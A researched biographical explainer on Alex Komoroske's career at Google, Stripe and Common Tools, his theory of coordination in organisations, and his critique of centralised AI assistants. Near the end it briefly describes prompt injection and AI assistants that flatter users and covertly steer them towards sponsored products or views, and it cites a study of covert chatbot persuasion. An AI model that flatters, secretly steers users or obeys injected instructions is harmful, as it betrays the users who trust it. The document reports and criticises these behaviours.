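# Alex Komoroske: career from Google and Stripe to Common Tools

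## What did Alex Komoroske study, and what did the Google years involve?

Alex Komoroske is an American product manager and writer who spent 13 years at Google, became head of corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe, and then co-founded Common Tools, a startup that aims to reimagine the web for AI. People interested in AI mostly discover Komoroske's work through *Bits and Bobs*, a weekly set of notes on technology and organisations, or through a manifesto for AI-powered software that does not hijack its users' attention. In *The Resonant Computing Manifesto*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and one of the manifesto's founding signatories, dates its launch to 5 December 2025.

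Most public information about Komoroske's early career comes from his own website and interviews, or from short biographies published with podcast episodes. The record is much more reliable for one event from his Google years, a 2013 split over browser code, because reporters covered it as it happened.

### The Wikipedia study

On a personal website, Komoroske traces a set of ideas about groups back to an undergraduate study of "the emergent power dynamics of Wikipedia's user community". "Emergent" here means that nobody designed them. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who cannot simply order one another to do a job, yet some end up with far more say than others over what an article contains and which rules apply.

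The website doesn't name the university, degree or year, or describe the study's method or findings. An unsigned wiki entry, *Alex Komoroske*, calls the work a thesis. This may well be right, but the entry is weak evidence. Komoroske interned at Google in 2007, in a programme that recruited undergraduates, so the study probably dates from the second half of the 2000s.

The Wikipedia study led Komoroske to believe that the same dynamics appear wherever people have autonomy and care deeply about the outcome. He says his best-known presentation, about slime molds, grew out of that study and later work on web standards.

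### The Associate Product Manager programme

A product manager decides what software should do and in what order to build it, then has to persuade engineers, designers, lawyers and marketers to support the plan, usually without being their boss. Google trains new graduates for this job in its Associate Product Manager programme. Komoroske says in Clearer Thinking's *Do organizations have to get slower as they grow?* (2022) that he joined the programme as an intern in 2007.

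Komoroske said the programme took roughly 45 people a year straight from undergraduate study. Members of a class did not compete directly with one another, so they had no reason to hoard information and could commiserate freely. A year later, the next class came to them for advice. He remembered their typical response as "I still have no idea what I'm doing", to which the newcomers replied that a year's experience was more than they had. After several classes, people from the programme worked in teams all over Google, and each knew and trusted colleagues in their own class and the classes on either side.

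Komoroske calls the result a gossip network and means it as praise. Someone about to work with an unfamiliar team can ask an old friend there what a particular person is like, and hear things that people don't write down, such as that the person is good at moving things forward but weak on the big picture. Komoroske later helped run the programme and mentored some of its members, so this is an insider's fond description. An employee who joined Google by another route would have had fewer such friends to ask.

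### Which jobs, and when

The fullest biography, printed with Lenny's Podcast's *Thinking like a gardener not a builder, organizing teams like slime mold*, starts with Search and with DoubleClick, Google's business for placing ads on other companies' websites. It then lists Chrome's Open Web Platform, augmented reality in Google Maps, and toolkits for company-wide strategy. The order appears chronological, but the biography gives no years for these jobs. The biography in Clearer Thinking omits Search, DoubleClick and the strategy work, and adds ambient computing. The two also differ on whether Komoroske "led" the Open Web Platform or "worked on" its product management team.

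The unsigned wiki entry is the only source for the length of the Chrome job, which it gives as eight years in the lead. If that is right, Chrome took up well over half of Komoroske's time at Google, leaving about five years for everything else. Press reports confirm that Komoroske was product manager for the Open Web Platform team in April 2013, during the Chrome years.

The date Komoroske left Google is also uncertain. By December 2022, Komoroske was speaking of the 13 years there in the past tense. Those years would have ended in 2020 if counted from the 2007 internship, or in 2021 or 2022 if counted from a first full-time job a year or so later.

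### Chrome and the Blink split

The web platform is the shared set of features and programming interfaces that browsers offer to websites, such as playing a video or asking for the user's location. No single company controls it. Google can add a feature to Chrome on its own, but most web developers will hesitate to rely on it until Safari and Firefox have it too. Product managers in this area therefore have to work with competitors as well as colleagues, and in April 2013 that cooperation broke down.

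Every browser contains a rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. The code might specify a heading, a picture and a button, and the engine works out where each goes and draws it. Two engines can draw the same page slightly differently, so web developers care a lot about how many engines there are.

Until 2013, Chrome and Apple's Safari shared an engine, WebKit, and engineers from both companies worked on its code. Apple had built WebKit from an older engine called KHTML and released it as open-source software in 2005, according to The Next Web's *Google forks Apple's Webkit to create Blink rendering engine for Chrome* (2013). Google later adopted it. On 3 April 2013, Google announced that it would fork WebKit, copying the code and developing the copy separately under the name Blink.

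Google's official reason was technical. In *Blink*, the announcement of the project, Barth (2013) explained that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, used a different multi-process architecture from other WebKit browsers. A multi-process architecture divides the browser's work among running programs, each with its own memory, so that a crash in one need not bring down the others. Supporting several such architectures in one engine had made the code steadily more complex for everyone.

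Komoroske and Linus Upson, Google's vice president of engineering for Chrome, explained this to the press. In a CNET story that Scientific American ran as *Google Parts Ways with Apple over WebKit, Launches Blink*, Komoroske said that the process design lies so deep in the software that one engine can hardly accommodate two versions of it. His example was the iframe, a page embedded inside another page, such as another company's advertisement on a news site. Google wanted to run each iframe in its own process. He said that would be "great for security and stability and performance" but would badly disrupt the other companies working on WebKit.

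The amount of shared code also mattered. Barth expected Google to remove 7 build systems (the tools that assemble source code into a working program) and more than 7,000 files, containing over 4.5 million lines, almost at once. InfoQ's *Google, Opera Fork WebKit. Samsung Joins Firefox to Push Servo* reproduced Google's list of possible improvements, which included a simpler way of looking after the code that would not need two full-time engineers every day.

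In TechCrunch's *google forks webkit and launches blink* (2013), Komoroske and Upson said that the engineering teams had entirely driven the decision to fork WebKit, and Upson added that management had asked "a lot of hard questions". As far as the reporting shows, Komoroske's part was to explain and defend the decision rather than make it. Some of his defence was plainly the company's line. His remark to CNET that multiple rendering engines "will spur innovation" repeats a phrase from Barth's announcement word for word.

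He also told TechCrunch that the collaboration with the other WebKit companies "has been fantastic". The engineers' messages, some of which CNET quoted, suggest that this was not the whole story. Barth had complained of a "growing trend of unilateral action by Apple in this project". Maciej Stachowiak of Apple replied that Apple could have taken an equally hard line when Google first brought its code into WebKit, but had not. Eric Seidel, who had worked on Safari before Chrome, wrote of a lack of trust and of a project that had turned into "us" and "them". *thoughts on blink* (2013), a post on the programmer's weblog wingolog, drew a conclusion that Google's spokespeople had avoided. It argued that people could have resolved the technical differences inside WebKit, but that the project had lacked the conditions for consensus, with "ample blame to go around". The technical and personal explanations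 are compatible, because a deep difference in design is much harder to live with when the people on either side have stopped trusting each other's judgement.

### What critics feared

The most practical worry came from web developers, who now had another engine to test their sites on. Project DISCO's *Stick A Fork In That Browser-Breakup Story, It's Done* conceded some extra work but pointed out that WebKit browsers already differed enough to need separate checks. Komoroske also acknowledged to CNET that as the two engines diverged, it would become "increasingly difficult to share a straightforward patch", so Google and Apple would each have to do work that one of them could previously have done for both.

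Others worried about Google's power. InfoQ noted that outside developers would have to follow Google's rules to gain a say in Blink, and wondered whether WebKit, now mainly in Apple's hands, could keep pace. MacDailyNews' *google forks webkit with new open source rendering engine blink* (2013) went further and accused Google of wanting to fragment the web and deprive Apple of shared work. The site openly favors Apple, and it based its case on an invented conversation between Google managers. Project DISCO gave a sensible reply to the general suspicion, arguing that open-source code would be a clumsy way to sabotage a rival because anyone can inspect and copy it.

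Google tried to address the compatibility worry by changing how it released experimental features. Browser makers used to release unfinished features under a prefix such as "-webkit-". Sites came to depend on the prefixed versions, and Mozilla and Opera had already complained about mobile sites that worked only in WebKit browsers. Google would keep the old prefixes in Blink to avoid breaking existing pages, but would put new experimental features behind a setting that users had to turn on. Komoroske presented the split as a stronger commitment to web standards, and this policy is the best evidence for that.

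Blink also drew praise from outside Google. In *Blink*, O'Callahan (2013) welcomed the new engine as good for the open web, having regretted Opera's recent decision to abandon its own. But the post cautioned that Blink was "a promise to deliver a different engine over time", and that on its first day it was still WebKit under another name.

### Designing for a hostile page

Komoroske put security first among the benefits of running iframes in separate processes. He did so because anyone designing a feature for the web platform must assume that a hostile page will use it. People choose which programs to install, but a browser, according to Rutgers University's *web security*, runs code from sites the user never chose to trust, and a single page may combine material from dozens of sources.

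Suppose browsers let any page read whatever the user last copied. An online word processor would use this for pasting, but a malicious page could collect a copied password in a single visit. The designer therefore has to find a limit, perhaps a permission prompt or a rule that the user must click first, before offering the feature even to honest pages.

The most important general limit is the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops code from one website reading data that belongs to another. Two pages share an origin only when the protocol, domain name and port number in their addresses all match. The University of Washington illustrates the rule with a user who has an unsafe site open in one tab and a bank account in another. Code on the unsafe site can ask the browser to fetch the user's recent transactions from the bank. If the browser attaches the user's login cookie, the bank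 replies as it would to the real customer. The same-origin policy stops the code from reading that reply, because the code comes from a different origin. Franziska Roesner, a professor at the university, recalled having to be very careful in the 1990s about which websites to visit, and said that people can now safely visit almost any.

The browser's own software enforces this rule, and bugs in that software can defeat it. If a malicious advertisement in an iframe exploits a flaw in the rendering engine, it may take over its whole process, along with any data from the surrounding page in the same memory. Giving the iframe its own process adds a second barrier. Komoroske said WebKit made this protection very difficult to build. He later criticised the same-origin policy itself while working on Common Tools.

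### Maps, ambient computing and strategy

Much less public information is available about Komoroske's jobs after Chrome. Lenny's Podcast says Komoroske "spearheaded" augmented reality in Google Maps, which draws directions over the live picture from a phone's camera. The Clearer Thinking biography mentions ambient computing, the industry's term for computing spread through the devices around a person instead of concentrated in one screen, but gives no job title or date.

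Komoroske's strategy work at Google is less clear. His biography on Lenny's Podcast describes toolkits to align strategy across the company "from the ground up", which suggests a way for teams to agree on a direction without waiting for executives to set one, but it does not describe their contents. The biography for O'Shaughnessy's March 2024 podcast episode, *complex adaptivity all the way down*, places Komoroske "in corporate strategy at Google and Stripe", as though he held such a post at both. Lenny's Podcast lists him as head of corporate strategy only at Stripe. The safer reading is that he did strategy work at Google, but his title there is unclear.

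In the Clearer Thinking interview, Komoroske described being responsible for teams spread across a large organisation, though he didn't name the products. One team looks after an old, messy piece of infrastructure and has to consider what trouble a precedent will cause in two years. Another is building something new and needs to find out quickly whether anyone wants it. The two will clash even though both are behaving sensibly. Komoroske learned to notice when people on one team used the word "they" in complaints about the other, which he took as a sign that the collaboration was in trouble.

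## What did Komoroske do at Stripe, and which ideas about organisations became known?

Komoroske became head of corporate strategy at Stripe, according to public accounts, which give almost no detail about the work. Revolution.Social, a podcast that interviewed Komoroske in 2026, mentions only "running Corporate Strategy at Stripe". *Alex Komoroske*, a short profile on the BMC notes site, gives the full title, as well as Komoroske's title at Google, director of product management.

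The dates are approximate. In *Alex Komoroske*, a podcast interview from mid-2024, the host Eric Jorgenson said Komoroske had spent three years at Stripe and had left to start something new. In the newsletter *Coordination Headwinds*, the management consultant Venkatesh Rao calls Komoroske "Stripe's head of strategy". The newsletter mentions Facebook's recent metaverse announcements, so it probably dates from late 2021. Komoroske would therefore have left Google by then, ruling out the latest of the possible departure dates.

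Komoroske has said little about Stripe in interviews. He told Jorgenson that working at "a payments company" introduced him to the ideas of Dee Hock, the founder of Visa, whose loose style of management he admires. He deliberately leaves company names out of many of his stories about office politics, so they can't reliably be attributed to Stripe.

His ideas about organisations are much better documented, mainly because of a slide presentation about slime molds. It was public by October 2021, when Roblog's *The Coordination Headwind* recommended it. Komoroske had developed earlier versions over several years, so the argument probably draws more on his time at Google than at Stripe.

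### The website in January 2023

In January 2023, komoroske.com was a list of things Komoroske had made and thought other people might enjoy. The slime mold presentation came first, followed by a flip book of about 200 slides on "gardening" platforms, meaning products that other people build on, as developers build on a browser. The flip book covered the balance of power on a platform, how to keep improving an existing one, and how to start a new one.

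Komoroske then wrote mostly in the Compendium, a website of short note cards that link to one another. He admitted that newcomers might find it overwhelming, and suggested starting with a Twitter bot that posted a few cards a day. His longer essays were on Medium. One explained Schelling points, which are options that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose them. The essay included interactive agent-based models, which let the reader watch how a group behaves when simulated individuals follow a few simple rules.

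The site also listed what Komoroske called "over-engineered, always-halfway-done" open-source projects. These included a tool for building agent-based models, a framework for board games, the software behind the Compendium, and a sudoku generator that grades puzzles by how hard people find them.

Another link led to the FLUX Collective, a group that publishes a weekly newsletter about systems thinking, the study of how the parts of something affect one another. Komoroske told Jorgenson that he had once written a newsletter on this subject inside a large company, and that an external version now existed. That version is probably FLUX. In one issue, he criticised a type of product strategy without naming the product he had in mind. When a vice president responsible for that product wrote to him, he expected a complaint, but the vice president said the issue had prompted a complete rethink,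 and came up with a better solution than Komoroske's.

The list had no section on AI, although ChatGPT had come out six weeks earlier. The slime mold presentation was still on the site in 2026.

### Why able people slow one another down

A slime mold is a colony of single-celled organisms that can behave like one creature. No cell is in charge, but the colony can spread out, find food and connect its food sources. Komoroske's slides include a slime mold that worked out a version of the Tokyo rail network. He thinks many technology companies work similarly, with their direction emerging from thousands of choices by employees who have a lot of freedom. He credits Steven Johnson's book *Emergence* as an influence, along with the Wikipedia study, which he confirms was his undergraduate thesis. His work on web standards also influenced his thinking. He told Jorgenson that browser makers were "constantly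 kicking each other under the table", a less flattering description than the one he gave reporters in 2013.

In the presentation, Komoroske argues that successful organisations get slower as they grow, even if everyone works hard, is good at the job and wants to cooperate. He calls the force responsible the coordination headwind.

Suppose a project needs ten people, and each is 99% likely to do their part at the right time. The chance that all ten do so is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. But good employees have other important work. If that lowers each person's likelihood to 95%, the project's chance falls to about 60%, and at 90% it falls to about 35%. Komoroske says the chance falls faster than linearly as the team grows, which is a slip, since each extra person lowers it slightly less than the one before. But he is right that ten people who are each very reliable can still make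 an unreliable team.

This calculation treats each person's choice as independent. Komoroske thinks the real odds are worse, because someone who suspects a project will fail has a good reason to work on something else, which makes failure more likely and gives everyone else the same reason.

Uncertainty makes it hard to know whether a project is worth doing. Komoroske compares a project to walking down a tunnel with boulders in it. An ordinary step takes perhaps an hour of work. A boulder is an unanswered question that the team has to stop and study, perhaps consulting everyone involved, and he estimates that this can easily take ten times as long. Behind the boulder there may be another one, or the team may find that the tunnel is much longer than it thought.

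Answering these questions requires people to talk to one another, and the number of possible conversations grows quickly with the size of the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Komoroske gave the example of someone who works with a team of 15 and a team of 40. The teams contain 105 and 780 pairs separately but 1,485 when combined, because each of the 15 can also have something to settle with each of the 40, which adds 600 pairs.

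| People | Pairs | Chance that no pair falls out, at a 1% risk per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% |
| 15 | 105 | 35% |
| 40 | 780 | 0.04% |
| 55 | 1,485 | 0.00003% |

The 1% risk is only an illustration, but it shows how much the model depends on another of Komoroske's assumptions, that a single serious falling-out sinks the project. Taken literally, the model implies that 40 people could almost never finish anything together, yet they often do. It explains well why large teams struggle, but nobody should use it to predict how much they will struggle.

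Komoroske calls the pair-count formula "a reasonable proxy for the upper bound", because a leader can tell 40 people something in one meeting. He thinks large organisations come closer to this bound than people expect, because much of what they need to know is awkward to say in a meeting. An engineer may doubt that another team is up to its task, or may know that a job the leader considers easy will be very hard. Such constraints tend to come out only in private conversations between people who trust each other.

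Trust is also likely to fall as everyone gets busier. Komoroske blames the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain our own failures by circumstances and other people's by their character. He might put his own lateness for coffee down to traffic but decide that a late friend doesn't value other people's time. An employee who has decided that another team is careless will find plenty of evidence in any confusing project and then share less with that team.

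When two people on the same team disagree, their manager can usually settle it. When their nearest shared boss is several layers up, more people get involved, the boss knows less about the details, and raising the problem feels like an attack. Komoroske's formula estimates this friction by raising the number of layers to the power of 1.3, so a pair three layers below their shared boss has about four times the friction of a pair with the same manager. He gives no data for the 1.3, so it is best read as a guess that friction grows faster than the number of layers.

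People respond to all this by adding meetings and tracking spreadsheets, or by going ahead alone, which creates new uncertainty for everyone else. They also hide problems. A team whose project is slightly behind may report it as on track, expecting to catch up before anyone notices. If every layer of management does the same, executives end up making plans based on a false picture of the company. Komoroske calls this kayfabe, after professional wrestling's word for a pretence that everyone keeps up. He thinks a little of it is useful, because few new projects would survive if someone said at the first meeting that they would fail.

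### Gardening, the adjacent possible and capping the downside

Komoroske's main advice is to think less like a builder, who plans a result and assembles it piece by piece, and more like a gardener, who plants many small things and gives more attention to the ones that grow. In his parable, the builder stacks heavy rocks while the gardener appears to waste time looking at pebbles, some of which turn out to be acorns.

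At work, an acorn might be a prototype or an hour spent encouraging a colleague with an unusual idea. Komoroske told Jorgenson that he spent about 70% of his time on what everyone expected of him and the rest on acorns. He once spent perhaps 40 hours helping a product manager turn a criticism of their division's strategy into seven slides. Colleagues liked the slides, but nothing happened until a reorganisation brought in a new vice president, who asked what to read first. Everyone recommended the slides, and they became the basis of the new strategy.

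Komoroske calls another technique a doorbell in the jungle. A team that is unsure whether anyone wants a feature can put a sign-up form at the bottom of its technical documentation instead of arguing about it for months. Anyone who reads that far and leaves an email address must want the feature quite badly, and if nobody signs up, the team has lost very little.

The adjacent possible is the set of next steps someone can take from where they are. Adjacent, a New York University journal that took its name from the term, credits it to the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Komoroske thinks companies greatly overestimate how large this set is, and so plan to ship in three months something that will take four years. But each step opens up new ones, and a series of small steps can end a long way from the start.

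To give the steps a direction, Komoroske recommends a "north star", a description of where the organisation could be in three to five years. It should be about two pages long, and everyone who reads it should agree that the future it describes is plausible and worth celebrating. Teams then choose whichever easy next step takes them closer to it. Without a north star, he says, they wander or make improvements that lead them into a tiny niche.

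Freedom to experiment also lets people make serious mistakes. Komoroske proposes limiting the damage such mistakes can do, as Chrome's designers did for hostile web pages. A company could build systems that make it very hard for any team to misuse personal data, and then worry less about what each team tries. He admits that no such limit is complete, because teams share things like the company's brand, and one team's leak of customer data harms the others too.

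Komoroske's best evidence that loose control can work is a story about a large, mature product. One year its leaders could not agree on priorities, so the staff fixed small annoyances and made things faster. The number of daily users grew more that year than in any other. The story is suggestive, but he doesn't name the product or give any figures, and something else may have caused the growth. His successes are also hard to judge because, as he says, people see only the acorns that grow. He complains that colleagues put such successes down to luck, but an outsider would often find it difficult to prove them wrong.

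### Praise and objections

Rao put the presentation among the five things he was most likely to send to clients. He didn't think its individual ideas were particularly new, but he was impressed by how well Komoroske had put them together. He saw it as a broader version of Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and compared the advice about small steps to Charles Lindblom's paper *The Science of Muddling Through*. Rao had seen the same trouble in groups of only 10 to 15 people. He expected modest benefits from understanding it, perhaps raising the success rate of attempts to fix it from 10% to 15%, though these figures are his estimates rather than measurements.

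People still recommend and discuss the presentation. *Slime Mold and Horse Enclosures* (2026), a newsletter, said it should be "required reading" for people who work with large organisations, and Revolution.Social began its interview by discussing the slime mold theory.

Programmers who discussed the slides on the forum Hacker News in 2026 raised more objections. One argued that a modern corporation cannot behave like a slime mold because a small group far from the daily work sets the goals, often attaching deadlines and financial targets before any team is involved. Another replied that Komoroske had been writing about Google, which had been a good example until recently.

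Another commenter thought Komoroske had chosen the wrong distinction, and that the important one is who has the authority to decide. They argued that an army can let small squads make their own decisions, but can't invade a country with a thousand squads that each do as they please. Someone else questioned the assumption that everyone is able, doubting that a company can hire its 200,000th employee as carefully as its first few hundred. One reader had first seen the slides about five years earlier and agreed with them, but still didn't know how to apply them.

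Komoroske had already addressed part of this in the Clearer Thinking interview, where he said that every organisation mixes central control with local freedom, and that central control works better when the problem is familiar and the goal is clear. A company might handle personnel complaints from the top while leaving product ideas to its teams. He also said that a slime mold without a north star "explores everything and does nothing", and that in practice the north star often comes from the top. Readers had told him modern armies delegate far more than his slides implied, and he suggested an early twentieth-century factory as a better example of rigid control.

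His answer to the objection about profits is weaker. He agrees that companies demand more efficiency as their growth slows, but thinks this is usually the wrong response. He also says a specific warning about what could go wrong will normally defeat a speculative idea unless the idea promises about ten times as much. He advises employees to keep up with the expected work and use the time left over for small bets that need few resources. This may give them a little freedom in a company run on quarterly targets, but it doesn't show executives how to persuade shareholders to accept different targets.

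## How did Komoroske come to write publicly about large language models?

Komoroske's writing about large language models (LLMs) grew out of a note-taking habit. LLMs are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn to interpret and produce language from huge amounts of text. Komoroske was already publishing *Bits and Bobs* in late 2023, and LLMs soon became one of its regular subjects.

### From private notes to a weekly series

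Recall's *Thinking like a gardener, slime mold, the adjacent possible* (2024), a machine-made summary of his interview with Lenny's Podcast, gives the fullest account of his writing routine. Komoroske takes quick notes during meetings and adds context to them every day or two. On Friday afternoons he rereads the week's notes and copies the ones that still interest him into a Google Doc. He rewrites these over the weekend and publishes them on Monday morning as *Bits and Bobs*.

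By October 2024 the document was about 600 pages long and slow to load. Komoroske said he writes it mainly for his own reflection and deliberately leaves it a little hard to follow.

It isn't clear when the series began. An entry in Bobbin's *Bits and Bobs 11/13/23* (2023), part of an independent index of the series, mentions something Komoroske had written the week before, so he had started by early November 2023. He was still publishing in June 2026.

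That November entry also describes a change to the Compendium, which by then included more than 10,000 private notes. Its software had found related notes by counting shared words. Komoroske switched it to OpenAI's embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A note about slow committees could now lead to one about traffic jams, even if they had few words in common. He said it felt like the change had made the system ten times as useful, so he had a personal reason to take the technology seriously.

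### The early ideas

In the same entry, Komoroske described a planning session about the long-term effects of LLMs. Scientific discovery sped up in every scenario the group explored. He proposed the rule "Humans must always pull the trigger", meaning that an LLM can suggest anything, but a person must make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

Komoroske saw a weakness in this rule. If the system is nearly always right, the person approving its suggestions will stop paying attention and be badly prepared when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the same problem in automated factories. Komoroske still liked the rule because it would give someone a reason to care about the outcome.

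He also preferred the term "LLMs" to "AI" when making predictions. He thought people who talk about "AI" tend to imagine unlimited abilities and so reach the same conclusion whatever question they start with.

Komoroske had just attended a conference at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. The talk that impressed him most was by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research, who had filled a simulation with thousands of short strings of random data. The software repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and put the strings back. After about six million rounds, working programs appeared that nobody had written. Komoroske had been interested in this kind of undesigned order since his study of Wikipedia. He ended the entry by suggesting that AI might be better understood as a medium connecting people than as a separate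 being.

More entries on LLMs followed in December 2023. By April 2024, in *Instead of handing your agency over to LLMs*, Komoroske (2024) was urging readers to use them to extend their own agency. He returned to this theme in Bobbin's *Bits and Bobs 7/1/24* (2024), using the image of a butler paid by your nosy mother or your employer. It matters whom the butler works for because he learns a great deal about the household.

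In the July entry he also argued that individuals were getting more out of LLMs than organisations were. An employee who uses an LLM to draft a report can spot and fix a bad paragraph, but when a company builds an LLM into an automated process, nobody is there to catch the mistakes, so a system that works 95% of the time may be useless to the company.

Simon Willison's weblog, which many programmers read for news about LLMs, brought some of these ideas to a wider audience. In April 2024, Willison (2025) quoted Komoroske's comparison of an LLM to a trained circus bear making porridge in your kitchen. Komoroske called it a miracle that the bear can do it at all, but warned that it is still a wild animal and might kill you, "accidentally or intentionally". In January 2025, Willison quoted Komoroske's view that LLMs should help people do more thinking, not less.

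### The argument against a single super-assistant

An aggregator is a company that gathers users in one place and so gains power over everyone who wants to reach them. Komoroske (2025) called aggregators "overlords" in *Bits and Bobs 2/3/25* and argued that each user matters so little to an aggregator that it has no reason to solve that user's particular problem.

He applied this idea to AI in *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, an essay published in Techdirt on 16 June 2025. It was a reply to "The Gentle Singularity", in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described AI gradually transforming society for the better.

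Komoroske found Altman's optimism compelling, agreed that AI would transform society, and believed that people at OpenAI genuinely wanted to build beneficial AI. He also accepted that the cost of building models might leave only a few companies making them, which he had thought unlikely in February. In Every's 2025 podcast interview *He’s Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*, he even said that he would do what OpenAI was doing if he were in Altman's position.

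His objection was about context, the personal data and history that an AI assistant holds about its user. The essay's central claim is that "whoever controls your context controls you". He told the podcast's host, Dan Shipper, that a model on its own retains nothing after answering a question, so users can easily swap one model for another. Context builds up over time. Someone who has told ChatGPT about their job, health and family for two years would lose a lot by moving to a competitor, and OpenAI would know a lot about how to persuade them.

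Komoroske had a mild example from his own experience. When ChatGPT gained a new memory feature, he asked what it knew about him, and its answer included the starting salary at his company. He had discussed a signing bonus with it six months earlier. Nobody had misused the information, but ChatGPT, unlike a human therapist, is also present at work. He imagined someone confiding in it as a therapist and then having those confidences appear on screen while they were showing something to their boss.

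He expected commercial pressure to make this worse. A company that profits from keeping people engaged has a reason to make its assistant flatter them. Once the assistant knows its users well, the company can steer them, without their noticing, towards sponsored products and later towards other behaviour that benefits the platform. Komoroske thought social media companies had already followed this path, and noted that many of their former executives now worked in AI. Good intentions would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from the business model.

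Shipper raised the good objection that ChatGPT's users had recently revolted when it became too flattering, whereas Facebook's users had not revolted over their feeds. People may expect more honesty from something that talks to them. Komoroske replied that users notice the egregious cases, and admitted that he enjoyed having Anthropic's Claude call his observations astute. His reply is plausible, but if it is right, users' complaints, or the lack of them, can't show how common the problem is.

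His technical remedy was to separate the context from the model. People could share the same computing infrastructure, but each would keep a private store of context that no company could read and that they could take to any service. He thought an export button was not enough, because the company could still read and analyse its copy of the data. In the interview he suggested running the private stores in the cloud, on hardware designed to keep even its operator from seeing the data.

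On the market side, the remedy was for users to pay for the service, giving it less reason to serve advertisers, and for many developers to build on open systems without a dominant company's permission. Komoroske told Shipper that payment was necessary but not sufficient, since ChatGPT sells subscriptions and, in his view, is still designed to maximise engagement.

The essay is about concentrated power and manipulation. Its "digital dictator" is dangerous because of the power it gives the company that runs it. The essay doesn't address loss of control, in which developers can't stop an AI system from pursuing aims they didn't intend. When Shipper brought up the fear that AI would kill people, Komoroske said he was more interested in the context layer than in the model. But a private store of context would not stop a model from doing harm while carrying out a task, and switching models would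 not help if they all had the same flaw. His 2023 rule about pulling the trigger addresses that danger more directly.

Komoroske turned the essay into the opening talk at O'Reilly's AI Codecon, a programming conference, on 9 September 2025. In the slides, titled *Why Centralized AI is Not Our Inevitable Future*, he called a company's super-assistant "a double agent". He also added a security problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in, for example, a web page or email and an AI system obeys them. He now called the alternative "resonant computing" instead of "intentional technology", the name he had used in June.

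### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

On 22 October 2025 Komoroske emailed a draft manifesto to his mailing list and asked readers to sign it. Its 14 drafters included Willison, the designer Maggie Appleton, the writer Samuel Arbesman and Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick. In a WIRED article quoted by Willison, Steven Levy wrote that the manifesto began with a casual suggestion in a group who felt that Big Tech had abandoned its early ideals.

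The drafters launched the final version on 4 December, local time, at WIRED's Big Interview event in San Francisco. The date follows from Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*, which places the launch in the afternoon, and Willison's post about it, which is timed at 1:19 a.m. on 5 December.

The manifesto borrows from the architect Christopher Alexander, who wanted to know why some buildings make people feel more alive and others deaden them. The drafters call the enlivening quality "resonance" and think most software lacks it, partly because developers had to build for an average user. AI can now adapt software to each person. The drafters expect this personalization to happen whatever anyone does, and they want it to serve people's own goals instead of keeping them glued to screens.

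They propose five principles for software. It should be private, leaving people in charge of their own context, and dedicated, with no conflict of interest between it and its user. It should be plural, so no single entity controls the digital spaces people inhabit, and adaptable to each person's needs. It should also be prosocial, helping people be better neighbours and collaborators. Komoroske's September slides already included four of these under the same names, with "decentralized" in place of "plural".

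The drafters softened the privacy principle before the launch. In October they wanted users to have "full control of their data and context". The final version makes people the "primary stewards" of their context and acknowledges that data often involves others. This is more realistic, since a message in some sense belongs to both the sender and the recipient, but it doesn't settle who decides when they disagree.

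Early signatories included the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*. In a 2026 newsletter, Resonant Computing named Esther Dyson, the founding chair of the internet's domain-name authority, and the video creator Hank Green as further signatories. In the same newsletter, it invited signatories to the first gathering, an evening of short talks in New York on 26 March 2026 organised by ex/ante, Betaworks and Analogue.

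### What critics said

The most detailed criticism came from Wesley Aptekar-Cassels, who quoted the whole manifesto and answered it passage by passage in *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* (wesleyac, 2025) on 7 December 2025.

The best of these objections is that the principles conflict with the technology meant to deliver them. Training a base model costs tens of millions of dollars, and the company that pays for it chooses the training data and what the model will refuse to do. Software built on that model inherits those choices, so it cannot work exclusively for its user, and power remains with the few companies that can afford the training. Keeping the user's context private doesn't change this, because the company's model still interprets that context. On this view, anyone who takes "dedicated" and "plural" seriously should start by putting LLMs into fewer products.

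Komoroske had given a partial answer in the Every interview, where he said a model's biases matter less when people can choose between several models that remember nothing about their users. Having a choice helps if the models differ in ways the user cares about, but other people still decide how each model behaves.

Aptekar-Cassels also thought the drafters had misdiagnosed the problem, arguing that bureaucracy and economic forces were isolating people long before computers sped up the process. Aptekar-Cassels also complained that the manifesto doesn't explain what "context" means or give an example of software that responds to each person's circumstances. The 2026 newsletter did offer examples of the principles in practice: a computer, some community software, and the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, which lets people take their identity and connections elsewhere. But it didn't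 present any of them as a use of AI.

The weblog gameboat accused the engineers and venture capitalists behind the manifesto of promoting a market they hoped to profit from. Komoroske does have a commercial interest, because he runs Common Tools, which is building the kind of alternative that the essay and manifesto recommend. Techdirt printed his job title under the essay, and the manifesto says its signatories are already building such tools. His interest is a reason to be more cautious about the proposed remedy than about the diagnosis, much of which other people can check.

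### How the predictions have held up

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertising in ChatGPT. In *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26*, Komoroske (2026) responded, "Shocker!" He thought OpenAI could in principle do it well, but he compared doing so to walking a tightrope over an alligator pit in a hurricane and doubted that the company had the right culture or incentives.

The announcement fits the path he had described seven months earlier, though advertising on a popular free service was fairly easy to predict. It doesn't show that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, which was his more serious concern. It is also in some tension with his argument in the 2024 podcast that LLMs cost too much to run for consumer startups to rely on advertising, although OpenAI is not a typical startup.

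In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Covert steering may be weaker than Komoroske feared, at least in politics, though people may be easier to steer when choosing what to buy.

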